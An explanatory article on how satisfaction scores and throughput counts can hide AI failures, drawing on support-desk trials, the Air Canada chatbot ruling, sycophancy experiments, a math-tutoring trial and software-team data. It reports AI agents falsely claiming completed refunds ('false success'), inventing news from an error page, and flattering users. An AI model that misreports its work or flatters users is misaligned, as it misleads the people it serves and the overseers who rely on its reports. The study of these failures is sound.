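# How satisfaction and throughput metrics hide AI failures from the organizations that deploy them

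## What the dashboards count and what they can miss

Organizations that deploy an AI system usually judge it by key performance indicators (KPIs), the numbers they use to decide whether an activity is succeeding. Many of these are satisfaction metrics, which record how users say they feel about a service, such as survey scores or the share of thumbs-up ratings. Others are throughput metrics, which record how much work gets done or how fast, such as cases closed, minutes per case or hours saved. Both kinds are cheap to collect and available within days, but they can improve while the system gives wrong answers, moves costs elsewhere or harms people whom nobody surveys.

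### A support desk and its dashboard

The table describes an imaginary support desk where an AI assistant answers 10,000 contacts a week. Most of the figures come from a randomized trial that Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) ran at the company T-Tech and reported in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*. For eight days, some customers with questions about a referral program got the old scripted bot and others got a new AI agent, with about 17,500 conversations in each group. The table scales the new agent's results to 10,000 contacts. The trial did not report cost per contact, so that row uses $0.99 per resolved conversation, the price that Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, gives for Fin, the support agent of the software company Intercom.

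| On the dashboard | Reading | Not on the dashboard | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction score | 4.4 out of 5, from the 880 customers who answered | Was the answer right? | About 930 contacts contain an error; about 70 contain a critical one |
| Containment rate (share of contacts that end without reaching a human agent) | 81% | Did the problem stay solved? | About 4,000 contacts lead to another within five days, some of them perhaps on a new question |
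| Handling time | 72 seconds of staff time per contact | What happened to people who gave up? | Nobody knows |
| Cost per contact | $0.80 in software fees | | |

A manager who sees only the left half will be pleased, and in T-Tech's case the manager would have been largely right. Containment rose from 63.3% with the old bot to 80.8% with the new agent. Experts found errors in 9.3% of the interactions they reviewed, down from 25.9%, and repeat contact within five days fell from 42.7% to 39.8%. But average satisfaction was 4.45 with the old bot and 4.38 with the new agent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The ratings did not reflect a drop of almost two-thirds in the error rate, so they might also miss a deterioration of that size.

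Few customers leave ratings. Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, analyzed 70,450 support conversations for the analytics firm Dimension Labs and found ratings on 5.55% of them. One customer gave the lowest score and wrote "I didn't figure it out. I gave up", in messages that the software had labeled neutral in tone.

In *Fin AI Agent reporting*, Sher lists how Intercom's Fin classifies conversations. "Confirmed resolved" covers customers who reply with positive feedback, and "assumed resolved" covers those who leave without giving negative feedback or asking for a person. "Abandoned" covers only people who leave before Fin could provide an answer. A frustrated customer who reads a useless answer and closes the window therefore counts as a resolution, and Intercom charges for it. Intercom reverses the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help,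 and does not charge when Fin detects frustration and hands over to a human. Fin's reporting also offers separate charts for confirmed and assumed resolutions, so a manager can check how much of the headline rate is assumed.

Telephone lines had this problem before chatbots did. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) tracks the average speed of answer on its national 800 number. In figures that SSA sent to Senator Collins, the average fell from 34.0 minutes in the fiscal year to April 2024 to 20.3 minutes in the same months a year later. The share of calls answered fell too, from 54.7% to 48.4%. Anyone watching the speed alone would have seen a clear improvement in a year when more than half of calls went unanswered. (By April 2026 both numbers had improved, to 8.4 minutes and 75%.)

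*SSA's Telephone Metrics*, an audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, examined whether the agency's phone figures were accurate. SSA (2025) announced that the auditors had found the figures accurate and the service clearly improved. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) reported from the same audit that the average speed of answer masked longer waits. Both accounts can be true, because a figure can accurately measure something narrower than readers assume.

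### From activity to outcome

People who evaluate aid projects have a standard way of separating a project's work from its effects. INTRAC's *Outputs outcomes and impact* (2024) describes a "results chain": inputs make activities possible, activities produce products or services (outputs), outputs start to bring about change (outcomes), and outcomes contribute to a wider impact. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) use a similar chain in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* to help organizations decide what to evaluate before they deploy AI. For a support desk, it helps to add the user's experience as a link between outputs and outcomes, because satisfaction metrics belong there.

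| Link | At the support desk | Common KPIs |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | The assistant reads messages, looks up records and drafts replies | Contacts handled, handling time, cost per contact |
| Output | Answers sent, conversations closed | Cases closed, containment rate |
| User experience | How the exchange felt to the customer | Satisfaction score, thumbs-up share, tone of messages |
| Outcome | The refund arrives, the account works, the problem stays solved | First-contact resolution, if somebody verifies it |

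First-contact resolution is the share of issues that a desk fully resolves without a callback, transfer or follow-up. Microsoft (2026) puts the industry average at around 70–75%. But a desk that calculates it from the absence of a second call counts people who gave up as people whose problems were resolved.

An AI assistant can be active and give a customer a prompt, courteous reply without completing the task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated the reservation and refunded $686, when the database has no record of either. Advani calls this "false success". In a set of 1,730 failed customer-service simulations, it occurred in 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail ones. The share was 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated user could check the result independently. This pattern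 is consistent with false claims surviving more easily when nobody else can check them, but Advani cautions that more settings with independent checks are needed to establish cause.

An outcome is the lasting result the organization deployed the system to achieve. A proxy is a measure that stands in for an outcome that is harder, slower or more expensive to observe. Thomas and Uminsky describe a model meant to predict strokes from medical records, which gave weight to accidental injuries and colonoscopies. The researchers had data on who had gone to a doctor, received the tests and ended up with the billing code, but not on who had a stroke, so the model largely picked out people who use a lot of health care.

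Using a proxy is often unavoidable and is not a mistake in itself. A proxy can be tested by checking whether good outcomes are more common among the cases it scores well than among all cases. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) applies this test to satisfaction ratings. Three people, working blind, rated 150 conversations between AI agents and simulated customers. The agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfied, compared with 57.3% of all 150. In that sample, the rating did not help predict whether the agent had succeeded.

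### Quiet failures and their neighbors

A value failure occurs when a system does not serve the interests or purpose for which the organization deployed it, regardless of its metrics. A quiet failure is a value failure that triggers no complaint, outage or alarm when it happens. Most failures in chatbot conversations may be quiet. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, estimate that monitoring for overt signals such as complaints would catch just 12% of failures in these conversations. According to the definitions reprinted in *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), the failure is hardest to identify when the user leaves with the goal unmet and writes nothing more.

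Unlike an outage, which stops pages from loading and triggers calls to engineers, a quiet failure can continue while every technical check passes. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 such incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs and more than 4,000 automated tests. The failures stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days, and about 70% were found because a person noticed something wrong in the system's output. In one, a web error page got into the material for a daily digest, and the language model reported a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened. Cloud engineers call it a "gray failure" when a system degrades while its monitors report good health. Wu calls the new variant "fail-plausible" because the user receives a convincing false report instead of an error. Wu studied one small system and chose incidents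 that had been silent, so the study is evidence of how long such failures can last, but not of how common they are.

The same thing can happen inside a single step. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes tool calls that return a success code and a well-formed response containing the wrong number.

Gaming requires somebody who wants the metric to move. When English hospitals faced targets for emergency-room waits in the 2000s, some kept patients queuing in ambulances, and others put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. According to Thomas and Uminsky, official numbers had 90% of patients getting seen in under four hours, while in a survey only 69% of patients said so. Gaming can produce quiet failures, but a quiet failure needs no cheat. At the imaginary desk the staff can be honest and the counts correct, and 930 contacts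 a week will still contain an error. (Nor does it need surrogation, the psychological slip by which people come to treat a measure as if it were the goal, though that makes the errors easier to ignore.)

A team can see a poor test score, but the score may not matter much in use. T-Tech's engineers tested eight configurations on 500 past conversations. The agent they later deployed scored lowest on addressing the customer's need, at 71.5%. The off-the-shelf model scored highest, at 89.0%, but 68.6% of its answers contained unsupported claims or broke the response rules. With live customers, the lowest-scoring agent made critical errors in 0.9% of reviewed conversations, compared with 2.8% and 3.1% for the two other in-house candidates, and it closed more conversations than either. A system with excellent scores can also fail unnoticed on something the test left out. Holmes and colleagues warn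 that deployment decisions often rest on numbers that look rigorous but offer only weak guidance about the particular setting.

### Hard cases

Suppose a customer asks for a refund that the rules do not allow, and the assistant correctly refuses. The customer gives it one star and demands a human. Satisfaction and containment both fall, but this is not a value failure if the rule itself is defensible. Measuring satisfaction in more detail only partly fixes the problem. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) uses a language model to estimate satisfaction with the agent's conduct separately from satisfaction with the result, so a caring agent who could not fix a defective product still scores well on conduct. But the result score depends on whether the customer got what they wanted, so it would still be low for the correct refusal. Somebody has to compare the refusal with the refund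 rules to learn that it was correct.

In the reverse case, the assistant promises a refund that the company will not pay. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal decision, describes something close to this. In November 2022, on the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket date, but Air Canada's actual policy did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights, applied within a week, and spent months corresponding with the airline before suing.

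The ruling doesn't mention a satisfaction rating, but a grieving customer who has just been told that a discount is available has good reason to leave a high one. Under a rule like Fin's, a chat that ended there would have counted as resolved. The deduction for customers who return to the same conversation would not have applied, because the chatbot had sent Moffatt to a refund form. By the definitions above, the value failure occurred when the chatbot gave the answer, and it stayed quiet until Moffatt tried to claim the discount.

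The most awkward case is a fast answer that is right for most people but does serious harm to a few. If the desk's 70 critical errors a week are of this kind, the system has failed those 70 people, but the average rating will barely change. If all 70 gave a 1 where they would otherwise have given a 5, and everyone else answered as before, the mean would fall by less than 0.03 points. T-Tech's trial could not distinguish even a difference of 0.075 from chance. At the trial's response rate of 8.8%, only about six of the 70 would rate the conversation.

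Whether the system as a whole counts as a value failure depends on its purpose and on the size of the harm. If each of the other 9,930 contacts saves the company $5 and each critical error costs a customer $1,000, the week's savings are $49,650 and the losses are $70,000. If each error costs $100 instead, the losses drop to $7,000, well below the savings, but the company still gets the savings while customers bear the losses. The satisfaction score could be the same in both cases.

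### What a delay costs

Churn (customers leaving), appeals and lawsuits are lagging indicators because they change only after the harm or benefit has occurred. A leading indicator changes early and reliably enough for an organization to act before the final outcome is known. Satisfaction scores are available early, but they are leading indicators only if they also predict the outcome.

The number of people a fault reaches before somebody notices it is roughly the number of contacts per week, times the share affected, times the number of weeks that pass. A wrong answer about refunds that affects 1% of the desk's contacts reaches 100 people a week. If it first surfaces in a quarterly churn report, 13 weeks later, it has reached 1,300. Air Canada took about that long, 89 days, to admit that its chatbot had used "misleading words" and to note the problem for correction. The tribunal ruled 460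 days after the chat, by which time an error at the same rate would have reached about 6,600 people. The desk makes 930 errors a week in all, or about 12,000 a quarter.

An assistant working from one faulty page tends to repeat the error to everyone who asks, whereas a clerk who misreads the refund policy misleads only the customers that clerk serves, and a colleague may well get it right. By the time churn rises, it reflects prices, competitors and the season as well as bad answers, so it may not help anyone find the cause. Correcting the page protects later customers, but the 1,300 who already have the wrong answer are still relying on it, and the company's records list most of their cases as resolved.

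## Why satisfied users may have been badly served

A manager who takes a high satisfaction score as evidence of good service relies on four premises, usually without stating them:

1. Users can judge whether the answer was right.
2. They rate it after they know its consequences.
3. The users who leave ratings resemble those who do not.
4. Users do not favor an assistant merely for agreeing with them.

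How well satisfaction reflects the quality of service depends on the task. A customer who asks an assistant to unlock an account can try the password at once, and probably doesn't want flattery. But one who asks whether an expense is tax-deductible may not find out if the answer was right until the tax office responds a year later.

### Whether users can judge the answer

People often ask a question because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to judge the response. In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, Potts and Sudhof describe a user who asked whether a newly hired employee in Stockholm would get parental leave. The model replied that the employee generally would, and explained Sweden's 480-day system in detail. But it left out a minimum period of employment that, according to the analysis, the employee had to complete first.

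Potts and Sudhof tried to count such cases. For the March 2026 version of their study, they sampled 196,704 conversations from WildChat and analyzed 168,563 of them. WildChat is a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT, from people who got free access in return for letting their conversations be published without identifying details. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tagged each conversation with signals such as a factual error, unwarranted confidence or a correction by the user, and noted the evidence for each tag. The study counted a failure as invisible if the user gave no overt sign of a problem. By this definition, 78% of failures were invisible.

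The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the conversation ends abruptly and without explanation. In the "silent mismatch", the model's response serves a different goal from the user's but is plausible enough that the user does not object. In the "confidence trap", the model gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. One user asked which US city had the most gun murders in 2019, and the model named Baltimore. When questioned further, it gave 348 homicides for Baltimore and 492 for Chicago, then named Chicago as the city with the most homicides, and the user never objected.

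The invisible share fell from 78% overall to 54.7% in conversations where the user wrote more than once. A user who asks one question and leaves has no second message in which to complain, so part of the 78% comes from the format of the data. A revised version of the study covers 100,000 conversations, 63% of which had only one message from the user. In that version, the invisible share was 79% overall and 50% in the longer conversations.

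The labels are open to question too. For the revision, three models tagged the signals, and Claude Opus 4.6 then classified each conversation from a short report of the tags, without reading the conversation. Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the failure labels when both worked from these reports, and on 86% when both worked from the transcripts. But two models that read the same summary can easily agree with each other and still disagree with a human expert. The standard also seems strict. Opus found a failure in 63% of conversations, and the problem signals include giving users more than they asked for, even though a user who silently accepts a correct but slightly long answer has not been misled.

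The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To test whether the pattern was out of date, Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. This is good evidence that the models have improved, but much weaker evidence that failures remain invisible, because no user saw the new answers or had a chance to object to them. Potts and Sudhof also both work at Bigspin AI, a company in this business, so they have a commercial interest in the problem, though they have published their code and data.

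The most important limit here is that a user's silence does not prove satisfaction. A user who gives up in disgust also counts toward the 78%, and might give one star if asked. The study does not establish how many of the silent users would have called themselves satisfied.

Some users catch far more AI failures than others. In the revised study, overt complaints were most characteristic of software development, where people can run the code and many are experts. *A paradox of AI fluency*, by the same authors, compares users by their skill with AI. Among the least fluent, 85.6% of failures were invisible, compared with 22.1% among the most fluent. The fluent users encountered failures more often, in 64% of conversations against 24%, but they also attempted harder tasks. The comparison is partly circular, because a model inferred each user's fluency from the same transcript, and one mark of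 low fluency was passively accepting the answer. Still, it fits the common experience that people who push back find more mistakes.

### Ratings that come too early

Users give most ratings at the end of a conversation, before they have acted on the answer. Jake Moffatt could have rated Air Canada's chatbot weeks before the airline refused the refund. Students who practice with an AI tutor can also be pleased with it without noticing that they learned less.

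*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for what it calls "disempowerment potential". This takes three forms: the assistant may distort what a user believes about reality, the user may hand over moral judgments to it, or the user may hand over decisions and actions that express personal values. An example of the third is asking Claude to script a message to a partner and sending it unchanged. The study compared ratings before and after users showed signs of having acted.

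The researchers used one Claude model to screen 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and another to grade the relevant ones from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of the second model's grades fell within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose match on a four-level scale. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

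To study user preferences, they used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than rated conversations overall. This was true for all three forms and across topics.

The share of thumbs-up ratings was well below the baseline when the transcript contained signs that a user had acted against their own values on Claude's advice or had adopted a moral view that was not really theirs. It stayed above the baseline when the user appeared to have adopted a false belief.

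The low ratings are partly a result of the method. The researchers counted an action or a moral view as distorted only if the user expressed regret or something close to it, and people who have just written "I should have listened to my own intuition" are unlikely to click thumbs-up. The high ratings from users with false beliefs are more informative. Most of these users kept their false beliefs, so a survey sent a month later would probably have found them just as pleased. Delaying the survey helps when the customer eventually discovers the failure, as with a refund that never arrives, but not when the user never finds out.

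The finding also calls for caution because a thumbs-up applied to the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Most of the work also took place at Anthropic, on its own product, though a finding that users approve of the product's worst conversations does not obviously flatter the company.

### Who leaves a rating

When fewer than one customer in ten leaves a rating, as at T-Tech and in Potteiger's data, the satisfaction score can be far from the rate among all customers. If 880 of 10,000 customers respond and 841 of them are satisfied, the score is 95.6%. The share of all customers who are satisfied could be anything from 8.4% to 99.6%, depending on how many of the other 9,120 were satisfied.

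It is hard to know whether satisfaction surveys overstate or understate how satisfied customers are. Customers who gave up may skip the survey, which would raise the score, but angry ones may seek it out and lower it. In its summary of the disempowerment study, Anthropic suggests that people tend to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad, so its rated sample probably contains too many of both.

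The mix can also change over time. In that sample, the share of conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, and Sharma and colleagues could not establish why. Claude may have made fewer basic mistakes, so that fewer people clicked thumbs-down over broken code and personal conversations made up more of the sample. A support desk's score can likewise rise because the service improved or because different customers answered the survey.

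### What the score shows when failures double

Suppose that 2,000 of the imaginary desk's 10,000 weekly contacts fail. In 78% of those, the customer doesn't notice the failure and gives a good rating, as do all customers whose contacts succeed. The other 22% give a bad rating, which makes 440 dissatisfied customers and a satisfaction score of 95.6%. If failures double to 4,000, there are 880 dissatisfied customers and the score is 91.2%. The success rate has fallen by 20 points, from 80% to 60%, but the dashboard shows a fall of only 4.4 points.

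If *f* is the share of contacts that fail and *h* is the share of failures that customers rate as successes, the score is

*S* = 1 − *f*(1 − *h*).

Each additional percentage point of failure lowers the score by 1 − *h* points, which is 0.22 when *h* is 78%. The assumptions are illustrative. The 78% comes from the ChatGPT transcripts, where it measures silence rather than good ratings. The table varies one assumption at a time.

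| Assumption | Score with 2,000 failures | Score with 4,000 failures | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 95.6% | 91.2% | 4.4 |
| Customers miss 55% of failures, close to the share in longer chats | 91.0% | 82.0% | 9.0 |
| 5% of well-served customers also give a bad rating | 91.6% | 88.2% | 3.4 |
| Dissatisfied customers are half as likely to respond | 97.8% | 95.4% | 2.4 |
| Dissatisfied customers are three times as likely to respond | 87.9% | 77.6% | 10.3 |
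| Customers miss 78% of failures at first, and 89% after the doubling | 95.6% | 95.6% | 0 |

In every row the score understates the change, though by very different amounts. The last row is the most troubling for anyone who deploys AI, because the score may not move if a new model makes twice as many errors but words them more convincingly. The score may also fall while the service stays the same or improves. If a company adds links to its policies so that customers can check the answers, they will catch more errors and may give lower ratings.

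The score also depends on how fluent the users are. If the failure rate were 20% for both the least and most fluent users, and *h* were the share of invisible failures that *A paradox of AI fluency* reports for each group, the score would be 97.1% for the least fluent and 84.4% for the most fluent. A product's score could therefore rise because it attracted many beginners, even if the product itself hadn't improved.

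Even a fall of 4.4 points can be hard to see. With 880 ratings a week, chance moves the score up or down by up to about two points, so a sudden doubling of failures would stand out. At a desk a tenth of the size, with 88 ratings a week, the margin is at least four points, and the same fall might not be noticeable. If the doubling took 20 weeks, the score would fall by 0.22 points a week, well within chance variation at either desk.

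Real ratings can be even less sensitive than this. By the formula, the drop in errors at T-Tech should have raised the share of satisfied customers by about 3.7 points, but the average rating did not rise. The comparison is rough, because an error does not always ruin a contact and an average out of five is not a share of satisfied customers.

### When users prefer agreement

When customers miss an AI system's failures, satisfaction scores change too little as its quality changes, but they usually still move in the right direction. They can move in the wrong direction if customers prefer an assistant that agrees with them. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users excessively.

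*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how common sycophancy is. The researchers gave 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and systems from Anthropic, Google and Meta, several thousand requests for personal advice and descriptions of questionable behavior. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. One set of prompts consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts in which the community had ruled against the writer, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

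They then ran three preregistered experiments (they committed to their analysis in advance) with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives over eight rounds with a live model that either endorsed or criticized what they had done.

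People who got the flattering replies were less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing or changing their behavior. Their willingness was 28% and 21% lower in the imagined disputes and 10% lower in the live conversations. Their belief that they were in the right was 62% and 43% stronger in the imagined disputes and 25% stronger in the live conversations. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologized or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one. Yet participants rated the flattering replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return for similar advice.

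One of the experiments showed especially clearly that readers can rate a reply lower without being less swayed by it. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written all of them. Participants rated the quality of the supposedly human replies 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale. But the label made no significant difference to how far the reply changed their view of the dispute or their willingness to repair it.

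The experiments had no neutral comparison group, so they do not show whether flattery raised the ratings or criticism lowered them. The researchers found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. For a company comparing two versions of an assistant, the distinction hardly matters, since the more flattering version gets higher ratings either way. A bigger problem is that nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts. Some of those 800 people may have been right not to apologize, and a critical reply would have served them worse. The imagined disputes avoid this problem if one trusts the forum's verdicts, but participants had less at stake in them. All the participants lived in the United States, and apart from the letters, the outcomes were stated intentions measured right after a single exchange.

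The problem is also smaller in some models and on some topics. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behavior in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic used the findings to train later models. Sycophancy is a smaller risk for a support desk that answers questions about parcels than for a service that gives marriage advice, although a customer who insists on a nonexistent right to a refund also wants agreement.

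Companies can make the problem worse by training on the ratings, as OpenAI did with a sycophantic update to GPT-4o that it had to withdraw in 2025. Other uses of human preferences may not have this effect. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a system that scores possible replies during training, which Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless ones. On 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, choosing the replies it scored highest made such replies neither much more nor much less common. That result is better than users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but selecting by the model's scores still did not reliably avoid disempowering replies.

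In some of those examples, the users may not have been badly served at all. In one, an overwhelmed person who has not eaten by 1pm and has a report due at 5pm asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply tells them to stop, eat something and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives similar advice but leaves the decision to them. The test counts the first reply as disempowering, but the preference model scored it higher. Many people would also prefer the first reply. A hungry person with a deadline may be right to want an instruction, and the researchers acknowledge that high ratings for such conversations could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". The harm is much easier to see when Claude confirms a user's belief that their colleagues are conspiring against them.

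### What satisfaction can still reveal

Low ratings are often better evidence than high ones. A customer who clicks thumbs-down has usually seen something go wrong, and the company can use the click to find the conversation and read it. The share of bad ratings that reflect real failures depends on how many well-served customers also give them. In the example with 2,000 failures, 440 customers give a bad rating because their contact failed. If 1% of the 8,000 well-served customers also give a bad rating, 85% of the bad ratings point to a failure. If 5% do, perhaps because they dislike a correct refusal, the figure falls to 52%.

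The share could be lower still. In Bodhwani and colleagues' simulated conversations, those that raters did not mark as satisfied were no more likely to be failures than the rest. But the raters were judging someone else's conversation, and a real customer would know they were still locked out of an account when an observer might miss it. An organization can find faults with little effort by reading its low-rated conversations, but the number of those conversations is a poor estimate of how many faults there are.

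Medicine has debated for longer whether satisfied people are well served. Fenton and colleagues (2012) found that patients who reported high satisfaction with their doctors had higher mortality. One explanation is that some doctors please patients by agreeing to tests and drugs they do not need, which would resemble sycophancy in AI. But the study was observational, so illness could instead have led to the high ratings. Seriously ill patients may see their doctors more often, come to depend on them and rate them warmly, and statistical adjustments for health may not capture how ill they were.

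Doyle and colleagues (2013) reviewed the wider research and found that good patient experience mostly goes together with safer and more effective care. A single surprising correlation should not outweigh a review of many studies, so citing only the mortality result is misleading. The two findings are compatible, however. A well-run hospital may both explain treatments clearly and prevent infections, so patients report better experiences at hospitals that provide better care. An individual patient can still be delighted with a prescription that does harm.

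They may also differ because questions about satisfaction and questions about experience measure different things. Patients who answer "How satisfied were you with your doctor?" are judging the care as a whole, including parts they cannot assess, whereas those who answer "Did anyone explain the side effects of your medicine?" are reporting something they witnessed. A support desk could also ask about experience instead of satisfaction. A customer may be unable to judge whether an explanation of the refund policy was correct, but can report two weeks later whether the money has arrived.

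## Why more finished tasks can mean less useful work

An organization that distrusts its customers' ratings can count finished tasks instead. The count doesn't depend on anyone's mood, and software can produce it immediately. But it can rise for reasons that have little to do with useful work. The service may get worse, so people need more of it. People may finish more with an AI's help but learn less. The rest of the work may pass to someone whose time nobody records. Or an AI agent may report a task as done when it isn't.

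### More searches from worse results

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a clear case of bad service raising activity at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing tests changes by randomly assigning some users to a new version and others to the existing one. In one experiment, a bug showed users very poor results, and searches per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Two of the top long-term goals of Microsoft's executives for Bing were its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the bug looked like a great success by those standards.

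People who didn't find what they wanted had to search again. The advertisements had not changed, but they looked more relevant beside the bad results, so people clicked on them more.

Kohavi and colleagues split the number of searches in a month into three factors:

searches = users × (sessions per user) × (searches per session)

A session is a period of activity that ends after 30 minutes without a search. The experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group, so the company can learn only from the other two factors. Sessions per user should go up because satisfied people come back, while searches per session should usually go down because people want to finish their task quickly.

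Suppose a user visits a search engine ten times a month and searches twice per visit, for a total of 20 searches. If the results get worse, the user might visit nine times and average 2.5 searches per visit, for a total of 22.5. Total searches rise by 12.5% even though the user comes back less often. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of how it judges experiments. Searches per session are harder to interpret, because a fall can mean that people found the answer sooner or gave up.

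The random assignment makes this strong evidence that bad results can raise both numbers in the short run. The paper's claim that users would eventually leave for a competitor is a prediction, which it supports by comparing the bug to a shop that raises its prices. The remedy also depends on having competitors. Someone who dislikes Bing can use Google, but someone with a question about their US pension has no alternative to the Social Security Administration. More visits per person are probably a bad sign there and at most support desks.

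At the imaginary desk from the first section, the same thing could happen without any bug. If 8,000 customers have a problem in a week and a quarter of them need a second contact, the desk handles 10,000 contacts. If the assistant's answers become vaguer and half of the customers need a second contact, it handles 12,000. The dashboard shows 20% more contacts handled at the same cost per contact, but the desk has spent 20% more to solve no more problems than before.

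### More practice problems solved, less learned

A school that gives its students an AI assistant can easily count the exercises they complete. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether that count reflects learning. The trial included nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a high school in Turkey in the fall of 2023. It covered four 90-minute math sessions on topics that made up about 15% of the semester's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

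One group practiced with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, a chat interface much like ordinary ChatGPT. The last group used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but had input from teachers and instructions to give hints instead of answers. All the students then took a test on the material without any AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the main results:

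| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Test without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | About the same |

A school that judged by practice scores would have ranked GPT Base above textbooks, even though students who used it learned less. GPT Tutor removed almost all of the harm but produced no extra learning, even though students using it solved more than twice as many problems. Bastani and colleagues concluded that the GPT Base students used the model as a "crutch".

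Surveying the students would not have corrected the mistake. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the test than they had. The satisfaction and throughput metrics were therefore wrong in the same direction, so a school that checked one against the other would have become more confident in its mistake.

The trial used a 2023 model that got many of the problems wrong. The students also took the test soon after practicing, so the trial does not show how much they would have known months later. A more accurate model would probably raise the practice scores further, but it wouldn't necessarily stop students from using it as a crutch, because they can copy a correct answer as easily as a wrong one.

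Adults can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant scored about 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for the others, and were not significantly faster. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers on the Turkish trial, has since run an experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a private school chain, described in a draft titled "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching". He told FutureEd, an education think tank, that teachers were potentially using AI to generate homework and lesson plans "with very minimal interaction", and that the output was not good enough.

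Whether this matters outside schools depends on what the organization needs from its employees. If it needs only the finished work and will always have the AI, their unaided ability may have little value. But many companies expect employees to check the AI's work and take over the cases it can't handle. Both tasks require knowledge that employees may not acquire if the AI does the work they would have learned from. If they don't, reviewers will miss mistakes years later, and counting this year's output won't reveal the problem.

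### Work that somebody else has to finish

Someone who uses AI to write a report in ten minutes saves time, but if the report is vague or wrong, a colleague has to work out what it means, correct it or ask for another. The first person's output still rises, and the extra work is recorded under the colleague's name, if at all.

In the *Harvard Business Review* article *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) define "workslop" as AI output that looks like good work but lacks the substance to advance the task. In their survey of 1,150 US office workers, 40% said they had received some in the past month. Recipients estimated that they spent just under two hours dealing with each case. Using respondents' salaries, the researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, and about $9 million a year for a company of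 10,000 people.

These figures are weaker than they look. Recipients estimated from memory how long they spent dealing with bad work, and they had to guess whether AI was involved. The survey did not measure how much time the senders saved, or how much bad work colleagues sent each other before AI. Some of the researchers work for BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers. The survey is decent evidence that bad AI-generated work takes up recipients' time and that many people notice it, but it doesn't show that AI makes companies less productive overall.

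Software provides better records because programmers' tools log each step. A programmer usually submits a change as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it is merged into the product. The analytics company Faros AI examined logs from more than 10,000 developers for *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). On teams that used AI heavily, developers merged 98% more pull requests, but review time rose by 91%. The requests were also much larger, and there were 9% more bugs per developer. A manager who counted only merged pull requests would see output almost double but would miss the extra review work and bugs.

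DORA, a Google research program that surveys software teams every year, distinguishes throughput (how often and how fast a team releases changes) from stability (how rarely those changes break something and need repair). In its 2024 report, teams that used more AI had slightly lower throughput and clearly lower stability. In the 2025 report, teams that used more AI had higher throughput but still had lower stability. The change in throughput suggests that the tools got better or that teams learned to use them.

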